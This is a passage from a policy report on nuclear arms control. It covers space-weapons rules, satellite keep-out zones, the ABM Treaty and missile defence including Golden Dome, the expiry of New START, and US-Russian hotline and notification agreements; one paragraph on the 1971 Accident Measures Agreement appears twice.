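The last column is the worst case. Even if the classifier causes only one in every hundred of each sensor's false alarms, but causes them in both sensors at once, joint false alarms become about eleven times as common as with independent sensors. An officer who did not know that the sensors shared software would rely on the third column of the table when the fourth was closer to the truth.

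A real attack on a satellite would both raise the leaders' estimate of *p* and remove one of the sensors they need for a cross-check. The example leaves out much that real officers would use, such as where the missiles seem to be going and how many are on the screen. A report of 500 missiles should lead to a different conclusion than a report of one.

### What the space rules cover

Three sets of rules, one of them still a draft, bear most directly on attacks in space.

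| Rule | Who is bound | How others can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article IV (1967): no nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit | More than 110 states, including the United States, Russia and China | National satellites and sensors; no inspections in orbit | Conventional weapons in orbit, missiles fired from the ground, jamming, cyber operations, close approaches |
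| Russian-Chinese draft treaty (2008, revised 2014): no weapons of any kind in space and no use of force against satellites | Nobody yet | The draft has no verification system | Building and testing anti-satellite weapons on the ground, cyber espionage, close approaches, probably temporary jamming |
| Moratorium on destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles (2022) | The United States and some three dozen other governments, by voluntary pledge | Radars and telescopes can see the debris | Use in war, tests that destroy nothing, weapons launched from other satellites, jamming, cyber operations, close approaches |

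In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 km above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025). Its radiation made large parts of space dangerous to spacecraft for five years. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in space, and Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty later banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither treaty prohibits a state from designing an orbital nuclear weapon and keeping it on the ground.

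In early 2024 US officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. They linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a satellite launched in 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 km up. US officials have said there is no evidence that Russia has deployed an operational weapon of this kind, according to Space4Peace's *U.S. Space Command to bring commercial firms into classified wargame*. Moscow accused the Biden administration of inventing the story to get more aid for Ukraine through Congress, according to GB News' *Britain and US ramp up drills*. The public evidence does not settle the matter. Russia has broken Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty if it placed a nuclear warhead in orbit, but not if it only tested components there.

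Detonating such a weapon would first destroy satellites in its line of sight, according to a Secure World Foundation report quoted in Defense One (2026). Radiation trapped around the Earth would then wear out others over weeks or months. A blast in low orbit would affect the most satellites, including Russia's own, though it would probably spare most warning satellites, which are much higher. Acton (2024), in *Space Nukes Are Bad*, argues that the weapon is dangerous partly because Washington knows Moscow might really use it. Presumably an American government that expected a detonation would be tempted to disable the weapon first, and Moscow could see that as an attack on its nuclear forces.

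The dispute reached the UN Security Council in April 2024. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution that reaffirmed the duty not to place nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop weapons for that purpose. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it, saying the text should have covered all weapons in space. Russia's own resolution the next month failed because it received seven of the nine votes it needed, with seven against. Russia is still bound by Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, which bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them for that purpose. The vetoed resolution would have filled that gap, although only as a political appeal.

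The Russian-Chinese draft treaty would ban every kind of weapon in orbit, and Russia and China have argued for it by pointing to American plans for space-based missile defences. But both countries have ground-based missiles that can destroy satellites, and the draft would let them keep building and testing these. The draft would also prohibit using force against satellites. In the 2014 version, force means deliberate damage, so a state could argue that jamming a signal for an hour does not count.

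Space weapons are also hard to define. A satellite that can dock with another to repair it can also break off the other's antenna. The Carnegie Endowment cites a US intelligence assessment that at least some of the inspection and repair systems China is developing could also work as weapons. Inspectors could examine such a satellite before launch and still not know how its owner would use it.

The moratorium avoids this problem because anyone with a good radar can see the event it covers. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American pledge in April 2022, five months after Russia blew up one of its own old satellites and created more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. That December, 155 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution supporting the idea, though Russia and China voted against it. The pledge is quite good as an environmental measure, but it does much less to prevent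 nuclear escalation, because a state that has kept it could still attack a warning satellite on the first day of a war.

Some analysts want a test ban for high orbits. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, lists an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude among the possible ways to protect the most important dual-use satellites. Townsend, in *Moving Beyond an ASAT Testing Ban*, explores the same idea but thinks the United States should not adopt a ban alone. As of 2021, no state had carried out a destructive test against a satellite at those heights. A ban would therefore not take away any capability that a state had demonstrated, and commanders might be slower to rely on an untested weapon.

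Diplomats are discussing all of this in a UN working group on preventing an arms race in outer space. The group is due to meet for two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028 and then make recommendations, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Governments have long disagreed about whether to regulate weapons, as Russia and China prefer, or behaviour, as most Western states do. The group was meant to bring the two camps together, but according to Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025), its first session got stuck in the old arguments. The researcher Jessica West saw only cautious progress at the second session, in July 2025, and no discussion of some of the main threats.

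PhilSA (2026), the Philippine space agency, reports that at the third session, in July 2026, its delegation spoke about protecting services that civilians rely on and about restraint in activities that could interfere with satellites. These topics come closer to addressing jamming than the existing rules do. But the group can only make recommendations, and so far it has not limited anything.

The main omissions are thus jamming, cyber operations and close approaches, which a state might also try first because they seem mild. A jammer can interrupt a satellite's signals without touching the satellite. A hacker who breaks into a ground station can do the same, as the Viasat attack showed, or can just spy. Acton has suggested a norm against any cyber interference with nuclear command and warning systems, but admits it would be very hard to define and carry out. One difficulty is that states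 are unlikely to give up espionage, which can look the same as sabotage.

### Keep-out zones

A close approach is easier to define than an intrusion because it can be defined by distance. In the 2021 Carnegie report, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi propose that China, Russia and the United States each promise to keep their satellites at least 700 km from the others' satellites in geostationary and Molniya orbits. This is behavioural arms control, which regulates what states do with their equipment but lets them keep it.

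The proposal concentrates on high orbits because satellites there are hard to attack. Ground-based lasers are too weak to damage them at that distance. A missile from the ground would take hours to arrive, and the target's owner could see the launch and perhaps move the satellite. The more serious threat is another satellite that waits in a nearby orbit and then closes in. A satellite that is only changing position can look the same, and a rule would help to tell the two apart.

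The detailed terms allow for ordinary traffic:

- The three governments would exchange confidential lists of the satellites they want to protect.
- A satellite could pass through another country's zone if its owner gave at least 24 hours' notice and stayed at least 250 km away.
- Only one satellite at a time could enter any of a given country's zones, so that nobody could use innocent-looking manoeuvres to put several attackers in place.

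When the report's authors checked positions in January 2021, only seven geostationary satellites would have had to move.

Each country would look for breaches with its own equipment. Telescopes on the ground can follow satellites by reflected sunlight, and infrared telescopes can do so in daytime, but clouds can block their view. Radio telescopes can locate a satellite while it is transmitting. Radars can measure a satellite's position if its rough location is already known. Telescopes in space can take frequent pictures but cost more. If a satellite is missing from its expected place, a country would have reason to search for it.

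A defender would have hours of warning. An economical manoeuvre from the edge of a zone to the centre would take about a day, but an attacker willing to burn as much fuel as a communications satellite normally uses in a year could do it in six hours. A defender that checked every three hours would detect this faster attacker at least three hours before it reached the centre, though the warning would be shorter if the attacker could shoot from a distance. Three hours is enough time to move a satellite and to telephone Moscow or Beijing to ask about the manoeuvre. The United States can probably already watch most of geostationary orbit well enough, but it is less clear whether Russia and China can.

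Dickey and Wilson (2023) argue in *Why There Should Not Be a Norm for "Minimum Safe Distance"* that minimum-distance zones around satellites are based on a misunderstanding of how objects move in orbit. A satellite cannot approach another from just any direction, because every change of speed also changes its orbit. A spherical zone is therefore too large in some directions and may give too little warning in others. They add that large zones would use up scarce space. Geostationary operators work in slots about 75 km wide, and Dickey and Wilson calculate that a zone 700 km across would eliminate ten of them. Operators also retire old satellites to a "graveyard" 300 to 500 km higher, which would lie inside the zones.

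Several of these objections apply better to a universal rule than to the Carnegie version. The lost slots would be closer to nineteen than ten, since 700 km is the radius of the proposed zone, but they would be closed only to government satellites of the two rival countries. Negotiators could write an exception for retired satellites. Dickey and Wilson's points about crowded low orbits and collisions with debris do not apply to a plan that covers only high orbits and does not aim to prevent accidents.

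The point about shape is better. A rule based on a satellite's path, and on whether it is drifting towards another satellite, would probably give more warning for the space it took up. It would also be harder to explain to a president in a crisis. A 700 km limit is crude, but everyone can measure it and agree on whether somebody has crossed it.

Dickey and Wilson are also right that many attacks do not require getting close to a satellite. A keep-out zone would not stop jamming or hacking. The Carnegie proposal also exempts private satellites, partly because the Outer Space Treaty does not allow states to claim parts of space. This leaves another gap, because a government could get close to a warning satellite by hiring a company that inspects or refuels satellites.

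The political obstacles are probably larger than the technical ones. China and Russia appear to want the ability to threaten American satellites in high orbits, and the United States may want the same ability against theirs. The Carnegie authors hope this will change as China and Russia come to depend more on their own satellites in high orbits. In *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits*, Acton and MacDonald (2021) urge the three governments to negotiate before a war, since negotiating during one would be nearly impossible. Five years later, the governments have not agreed on any such zones.

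The United States could take some steps without waiting for an agreement. Acton recommends that a senior Pentagon official check war plans and equipment purchases for the risk of unintended escalation, which would cost little and commit nobody to anything. Another option is to replace a few very capable satellites with many simpler ones, so that losing one matters less and an enemy has less reason to attack it. But if the new satellites are in low orbit, a single nuclear explosion could disable many of them.

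## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and what its end changed

Some of the satellites that the United States plans to put in low orbit would be weapons. The Space Force is developing orbiting interceptors that would destroy enemy missiles in flight. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited such weapons until 2002. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave nearly all of their territory undefended against each other's long-range missiles.

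The negotiators limited missile defences because a defence, though it kills nobody, changes what the other side's missiles can do. They also tried to cover technologies that did not exist yet, with mixed results.

### What the treaty prohibited

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Under Article I, neither country could defend its whole territory or lay the groundwork for doing so. Article III allowed each country to defend two sites, its capital and one field of missile silos. Each site had to fit within a circle of 150 km radius and could have at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose the silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and shut the site down in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

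Other rules made it harder to turn a small defence into a large one quickly:

- Neither side could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.
- A launcher could fire only one interceptor at a time, and rapid reloading was off limits.
- Neither side could give its other missiles, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop long-range ones.
- New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar in the interior could also guide interceptors.

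The rule on radars mattered because a large radar takes years to build, while a factory can produce interceptors much faster. American negotiators raised this concern as early as July 1970, when they told the Soviet delegation that its existing warning radars had significant potential for missile defence, according to the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompanied the treaty.

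That document also contains Agreed Statement D, which covers defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. Under it, the two governments would discuss limits on any new device that could replace an interceptor, launcher or ABM radar, and could then amend the treaty.

Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and sensors, without inspections. The treaty was the first arms control agreement to call these "national technical means", as Krepon (2010) notes in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*. Article XII prohibited interfering with such verification and deliberately concealing things from it. Disputes went to a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries could also raise accidental interference with satellites and "possible changes in the strategic situation".

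### Why the negotiators linked defences to missiles

A country that fears for its ability to retaliate can respond to a rival's missile defences by building more missiles. This makes sense if an extra missile costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it, but both sides then spend more without becoming safer. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's preamble accordingly describes limits on defences as "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

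A missile defence can also make a first strike more tempting. Interceptors that could never stop a full attack might stop the few missiles an enemy has left after a first strike destroys most of them. In a crisis, each side may then worry that the other is about to strike.

Nixon and Brezhnev therefore signed an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles the same day. Under its text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, disputes would go to the same commission, and the two sides again promised to keep negotiating. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, had warned that the United States might leave the ABM Treaty if fuller limits on offensive weapons did not follow within five years.

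The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries put more warheads on each missile. It expired in 1977, and the US Senate never voted on its successor, SALT II. The United States still stayed in the ABM Treaty for another quarter of a century.

### An example with 100 interceptors

A hypothetical example can show how a missile defence and a first strike work together. Country A has 100 interceptors, the number the treaty allowed at one site, and each has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target. Country B has 300 missiles with one warhead each. If B fires them all, A stops about 70 and 230 get through, so the defence is nearly worthless.

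If A strikes first and destroys half of B's missiles on the ground, B retaliates with the other 150. A again stops about 70, so about 80 get through, which is still a catastrophe for A.

If only 30 of B's missiles survived, A could fire three interceptors at each. The chance that all three miss is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so on average about 0.8 warheads (30 × 0.027) would get through.

AI could reduce the number of B's warheads that survive a first strike. Suppose B hides its missiles on trucks, and A develops software that finds them by combining satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals. The number of surviving warheads falls from 150 to 75. A can now fire two interceptors at each of 25 warheads and one at each of the other 50. About 17 get through (25 × 0.09 + 50 × 0.3).

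| Warheads that survive A's first strike | How A uses its interceptors | Average number that get through | Share that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | One each at 100 warheads, none at 50 | 80 | 53% |
| 75 | Two each at 25, one each at 50 | 17 | 23% |
| 60 | Two each at 40, one each at 20 | 10 | 16% |
| 30 | Three each, with ten left over | 0.8 | 3% |

Halving the number of surviving missiles from 150 to 75 cuts the number that get through A's defences by almost four-fifths. A would need about 280 interceptors to achieve the same result by expanding its defences, which would obviously breach the treaty. With better tracking, A still has 100 interceptors at one site and B still has 300 missiles, so nothing limited by the ABM Treaty or by a cap on missiles has changed.

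Agreed Statement D would not have helped B, because software that finds trucks does not replace an interceptor, a launcher or an ABM radar. B could have raised the matter in the Commission as a change in the strategic situation. But A would not have been obliged to agree to anything, and B might not have known the software existed.

Even with the low average in the last row, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through, which would deter most leaders. The calculation also overstates how well the defence would work, because it assumes that interceptors fail independently. A good decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the other two. In the worst case, three interceptors are no better than one, and about nine of the 30 warheads would get through on average. But B's planners cannot count on A's interceptors failing, so they might build more missiles or prepare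 to launch on warning.

### How new technology strained the treaty

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its scientists studied lasers and other weapons, many of them intended for orbit, that might protect the whole United States. The treaty allowed research, but Article V prohibited developing or testing space-based missile defences.

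In October 1985 the Reagan administration adopted the "broad interpretation" of the treaty. Under this interpretation, the main articles covered only the kinds of interceptors, launchers and radars that existed in 1972. Newer technology fell under Agreed Statement D, which required discussion only before deployment, so the United States could develop and test a laser in orbit. The administration's lawyers had a reasonable argument that the negotiators would not have needed a separate statement about future inventions if the articles already covered them.

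The narrow interpretation fits the text better. Article II defines an ABM system by its purpose and describes it as "currently consisting of" three kinds of component, which suggests that the list could change. Article V prohibits space-based systems without mentioning how they work. Agreed Statement D still had a use under this interpretation, since it set out how the parties should handle a laser at a permitted ground site. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and the Senate's 1972 debate and concluded that the Senate had approved the narrow interpretation. Congress then refused to fund tests that went beyond it, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

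Meanwhile the Soviet Union was building a huge radar that broke the treaty. In 1983 American satellites spotted it under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the agreed statements allowed. Washington said its position and direction made sense only for early warning. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union later dismantled it.

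The case is fairly good evidence that satellites can help verify a treaty. The United States found the violation before the radar was operating, though it took six years to get an admission. It helped that the radar was the size of a large building and that the treaty had a simple rule about where such radars could stand. Satellite photographs could not reveal a tracking algorithm.

The next problem came from defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty did not limit. After Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, the United States wanted better defences of this kind. But an interceptor fast enough to stop a missile with a range of 3,000 km may also have some ability to stop an intercontinental one, and the treaty did not define the boundary between the two kinds of defence.

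American and Russian negotiators spent several years working out which missile defences the treaty allowed. A list of treaty documents kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) includes a framework from November 1995, and the two governments signed the final demarcation agreements in New York on 26 September 1997. A defence with interceptors no faster than 3 km per second was legal if nobody tested it against targets that flew faster than 5 km per second or further than 3,500 km. The same limits on targets applied to faster interceptors, but the two sides could not agree on whether every such system was legal.

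Limits on missile defences were still linked to cuts in offensive weapons. Documents published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, show that the same ceremony included a protocol to ease Russia's worries about the cost of dismantling weapons under the 1993 START II treaty. Russia's parliament approved the package in 2000, but President Bill Clinton never sent the demarcation agreements to the Senate, where many Republicans opposed the ABM Treaty itself, so they never took effect.

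### The American withdrawal

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left the treaty six months later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Within days, builders broke ground in Alaska on a test site that the treaty would have prohibited.

Bush argued that the treaty was made for a hostile relationship with the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. He said the new danger came from terrorists and from states such as North Korea, which had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. A few dozen interceptors might stop a small North Korean attack but could not stop Russia's thousands of warheads, so in his view Russia had no reason to fear them. The treaty banned even a limited defence of the whole country, as well as tests of sea-based and mobile systems that might work better than silos in Alaska.

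President Vladimir Putin called the US decision to withdraw a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russian officials worried more about what the United States might build later. The treaty had prohibited even "a base" for a national missile defence, because a country that already has the radars and command networks can add interceptors quickly.

China, which had never been a party to the treaty, also objected, and its case was stronger than Russia's. At the time it had around 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland. In the example above, A could fire five interceptors at each of 20 warheads and have about a 95 percent chance of stopping them all, even without a first strike. Real interceptors are probably much less reliable than those in the example, but Chinese planners could not assume they would stay that way. Bush argued that a thin defence could not stop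 a large force, which answered Putin's objection but did little to reassure Beijing.

Russia responded to the US withdrawal by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Such missiles are tempting targets for a first strike in a crisis. It is hard to say how much difference the withdrawal made here, since START II had never entered into force and Russia had other reasons to dislike it.

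Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, dates the decline of US-Russian nuclear arms control from the end of the ABM Treaty. The decline was slow, however, and the two countries still signed a treaty on further cuts in May 2002 and New START in 2010. In New START's preamble, they acknowledged that defences matter more as offensive weapons become fewer, as the table also suggests. But the treaty's limits applied almost entirely to offensive weapons.

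### New Russian weapons and China's build-up

In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and called them Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. They included a manoeuvrable gliding warhead, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that can take long detours around defences, and a nuclear-powered torpedo, which interceptors in space cannot hit. New START covered the gliding warhead because it rides on a long-range ballistic missile, but did not cover the cruise missile or the torpedo. It also did not cover the shorter-range Oreshnik missile, which Russia used for the second time on 8 January 2026, according to PRIO's *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*.

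Putin had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, and Soviet engineers had begun work on gliding warheads in the 1980s, while the treaty was in force. But they were responding partly to SDI, which supports the broader idea that a serious attempt at defence leads the other side to look for ways round it, even before the defence works.

China's arsenal roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, according to Messmer. AFP's *China shuns calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses* (2026) cites SIPRI estimates of at least 600 warheads and growth of about 100 a year. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. American missile defence plausibly explains some of this growth, but probably not all of it, because China waited almost twenty years after the US withdrew from the treaty before expanding quickly. Better American conventional weapons, the possibility of war over Taiwan and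 a wish for great-power status could all have contributed.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including attacks by Russia and China. The project, now called Golden Dome, would defend the whole country and place interceptors in space, both of which the ABM Treaty had banned.

The current plan is more modest than the order. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described two stages in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028, the Pentagon would connect existing systems to protect against an attack by a smaller nuclear state or a "decapitation" strike, which aims to kill a country's leaders before they can respond. By 2035, it would add newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons. Guetlein puts the cost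 at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes independent estimates for Congress, estimated that a system meeting the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

Most of the CBO's estimate is for weapons in space. Its design has 7,800 orbiting interceptors but could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every ninety minutes and spends little of that time near any particular launch site. The engines of a modern solid-fuel missile burn for less than three minutes, so only nearby interceptors can reach the missile before it releases its warheads. A Russian submarine can carry sixteen missiles, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. If it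 fired them all together, the space layer in the CBO's design could not engage every one.

The Pentagon may never build this layer. Twelve companies passed the first ground tests in the summer of 2026, but the Pentagon has since dropped SpaceX and four others from parts of the competition, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*. Flight tests should begin in 2027. Guetlein has said he will cancel the interceptors if they cost too much, and Democrats who doubt the project take control of Congress in January.

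Critics often call Golden Dome both useless and dangerous, and these criticisms can both be true. A system too weak to stop a full Russian attack might still stop what *War on the Rocks* calls a "ragged retaliation", the disorganised response of a country that has already lost most of its missiles. Russian and Chinese planners also have to prepare for the possibility that the system works better than expected. *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the CBO making a similar point, that the strategic effects depend on how adversaries perceive the system and how they respond.

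In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia complained that Golden Dome upsets the balance between offence and defence. Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers* reports that they also objected to its plans for disabling missiles before launch. The complaint has some substance, because the interceptor example combines missile defence with the ability to disable missiles before launch. But it is also selective, because Russia still has interceptors around Moscow and China has tested its own.

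The first stage could even reduce the danger of a hasty launch, because a president who expects to survive a surprise attack has less reason to order one within minutes, before anyone can be sure that the warning is real. But to Moscow or Beijing, a network built to protect American leaders would look much like the start of a larger defence. The Pentagon has encouraged that view by also aiming to defeat "large missile barrages" in its 2026 National Defense Strategy, according to Space War.

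### The end of New START

The limits on offensive weapons ended when New START expired on 5 February 2026, as the limits on defences had ended with the ABM Treaty. New START had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges, as Messmer points out, and it left out the new weapons that the treaty did not count. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned it down. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a modernised one. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, insisted that it include China.

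The United States and Russia can now add warheads to missiles they already have. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) cites some estimates that the United States could deploy 1,900 more within a decade. Russia also has a large reserve of warheads.

Much of the information New START provided was lost before the treaty ended. When the system worked, it provided up to eighteen inspections a year by each side and about 2,000 notifications, according to Edward Ifft in the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia ended the data exchange in 2023. By the treaty's last year, the two sides used satellites for most of the checking. Satellite images show silos, submarines and bombers clearly enough to count them fairly well, but they don't show how many warheads are inside a missile.

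The legal protection for those satellites expired with New START, which had repeated the ABM Treaty's ban on interfering with national technical means. Most other agreements with such a clause have ended or never took effect. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which is on Krepon's 2010 list, may still be in force. It limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and renews itself every five years unless a party gives notice. Even if it does still apply, it protects satellites only while they check compliance with that limit. China was never bound by New START's clause.

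CFR warns that if someone now blinds or interferes with an early-warning satellite, analysts could suspect an attack. They might well have suspected one before February too, since a government willing to break such a clear promise would have looked especially threatening. The ban probably did more good by discouraging interference and so reducing the number of ambiguous incidents. It never fully protected warning satellites, because it covered them only in their role of verifying the treaty.

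New START had also prohibited deliberately hiding nuclear forces from satellites. Actualno's *Отвъд бойните глави*, a Bulgarian summary of an article in *Foreign Policy*, argues that Russia and the United States are now free to hide more and have a reason to do so. Satellites have become much better at finding things, and a government that fears a first strike may decide that openness is too risky. China, which has never been bound by such a treaty, already disguises mobile missiles as civilian trucks and keeps others in tunnels. Hiding missiles would partly offset the better tracking in the interceptor example and might make a first strike less tempting. But it would also make any future limit harder to verify.

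### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, China, for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Global Times' *Full text* (2026) reproduces their declaration, which has four short points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. In the last, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

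The declaration contains no limits, timetable or method of verification, and it does not mention missile defence, satellites or AI. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Kimball considers it weaker than a January 2022 statement in which the same three countries, with Britain and France, also endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Those five countries have held regular talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

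There are some small reasons for hope. China and the United States had held no formal talks on nuclear arms control since November 2023, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the three countries are to discuss reducing nuclear risks. It also notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that Russia and the United States make deep cuts first. The omission may mean little, because Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask him to give up 2,000 weapons.

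A better offer might not overcome China's reasons for resisting limits. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its force has to survive an attack, and it relies on secrecy to protect that force. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis, argues that exchanging data would in effect give the United States a list of targets. It adds that China's conditions include an end to American missile defence.

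Under one modest proposal, the United States, Russia and China would all keep voluntarily to New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* cites the analyst Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. Beijing would therefore give up little by agreeing, which makes the idea more realistic than most. But the cap would apply only to offensive weapons, whereas Nixon and Brezhnev limited both missiles and defences in 1972. China would have to accept a ceiling on its missiles while the United States remained free to build as many interceptors as it could afford.

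## Hotlines and notification agreements since 1963

Hotlines and notification agreements are confidence-building measures that give governments a way to exchange information and sometimes require them to send it. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia apparently still warn each other before testing a long-range missile, even though they no longer limit each other's long-range missiles. The agreement has outlasted both the ABM Treaty and New START.

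### What each agreement requires

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed the American and Soviet governments that their leaders needed a faster way to exchange messages. On 20 June 1963 they signed the hotline agreement, which is reproduced in the State Department's edition of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). The hotline was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone often shown in films. Its cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language. A written message takes longer than a phone call, but a translator can check it.

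Each government had to keep its end of the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither was required to send any. On the day of the signing, President John F. Kennedy called the link a "limited but practical step forward in arms control".

The Accident Measures Agreement of 1971 went further and made some messages compulsory. Under its text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), each country must tell the other about:

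- any accident or unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon might detonate
- unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect
- signs of interference with those systems or their communications
- planned missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction

The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each side to notify the other immediately of three kinds of event if they could create a risk of nuclear war: an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, the detection of unidentified objects by missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or related communications. Each side must also give advance notice of planned missile launches that will extend beyond its territory in the direction of the other. Urgent messages should normally go over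 the hotline.

The duty to report interference, in Article 3, is one of the few rules in nuclear arms control that would cover a cyberattack. It does not specify how the interference must happen, so a jammed satellite or a hacked ground station would count. But Article 3 does not prohibit interference, and the duty to report falls on the victim. If the United States found malicious software in its warning network, it might have to tell Moscow, even if it suspected that Moscow had put it there. The report would give Russia a chance to explain or deny the intrusion before anyone acted on a guess. Compliance is almost impossible to verify, because the victim may be the only party that knows about the interference, and it has a good reason to hide that its warning system is impaired.

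The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 covers ships and aircraft. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces it partly to a May 1968 accident in which a Soviet bomber crashed while flying low over an American aircraft carrier off Norway. The agreement lists behaviour to avoid, gives crews signals to use and has the two navies report dangerous incidents directly to each other. They must also publish a warning three to five days before doing anything that endangers ships or aircraft. The warning gives a zone and a time but need not identify the hazard as a missile. The two navies have met to review the agreement nearly every year since 1972.

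In 1983 Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and discuss nuclear doctrine. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023), Soviet negotiators wanted something narrower. Under the agreement of September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each opened a centre to pass on the notices that other agreements require. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance notes that the centres were not meant to manage crises. Either side may also send other messages to show goodwill.

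The 1971 rule required notice only for missiles that flew towards the other country. Under the launch notification agreement of May 1988, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. The notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will land, and it remains valid for four days. Compliance is fairly easy to check because infrared satellites will detect even an unannounced launch.

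In 2013 the United States and Russia began to use the centres for cyber incidents as well.

| Agreement | What a government must send | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Nothing; leaders may send what they like | In an emergency | In force |
| Accident Measures (1971) | Nuclear accidents, unidentified objects, interference with warning systems, some launches | Immediately; launches in advance | In force, with no end date |
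| Incidents at Sea (1972) | Dangerous incidents, hazard warnings | Hazards three to five days ahead | In force; renews every three years |
| Risk reduction centres (1987) | Notices that other agreements require | As those agreements specify | In force and in use |
| Launch notification (1988) | Date, launch area and impact area | At least 24 hours ahead | In force and apparently in use |
| Cyber notices (2013) | Information about serious cyber incidents, by voluntary arrangement | As needed | Current use unclear |

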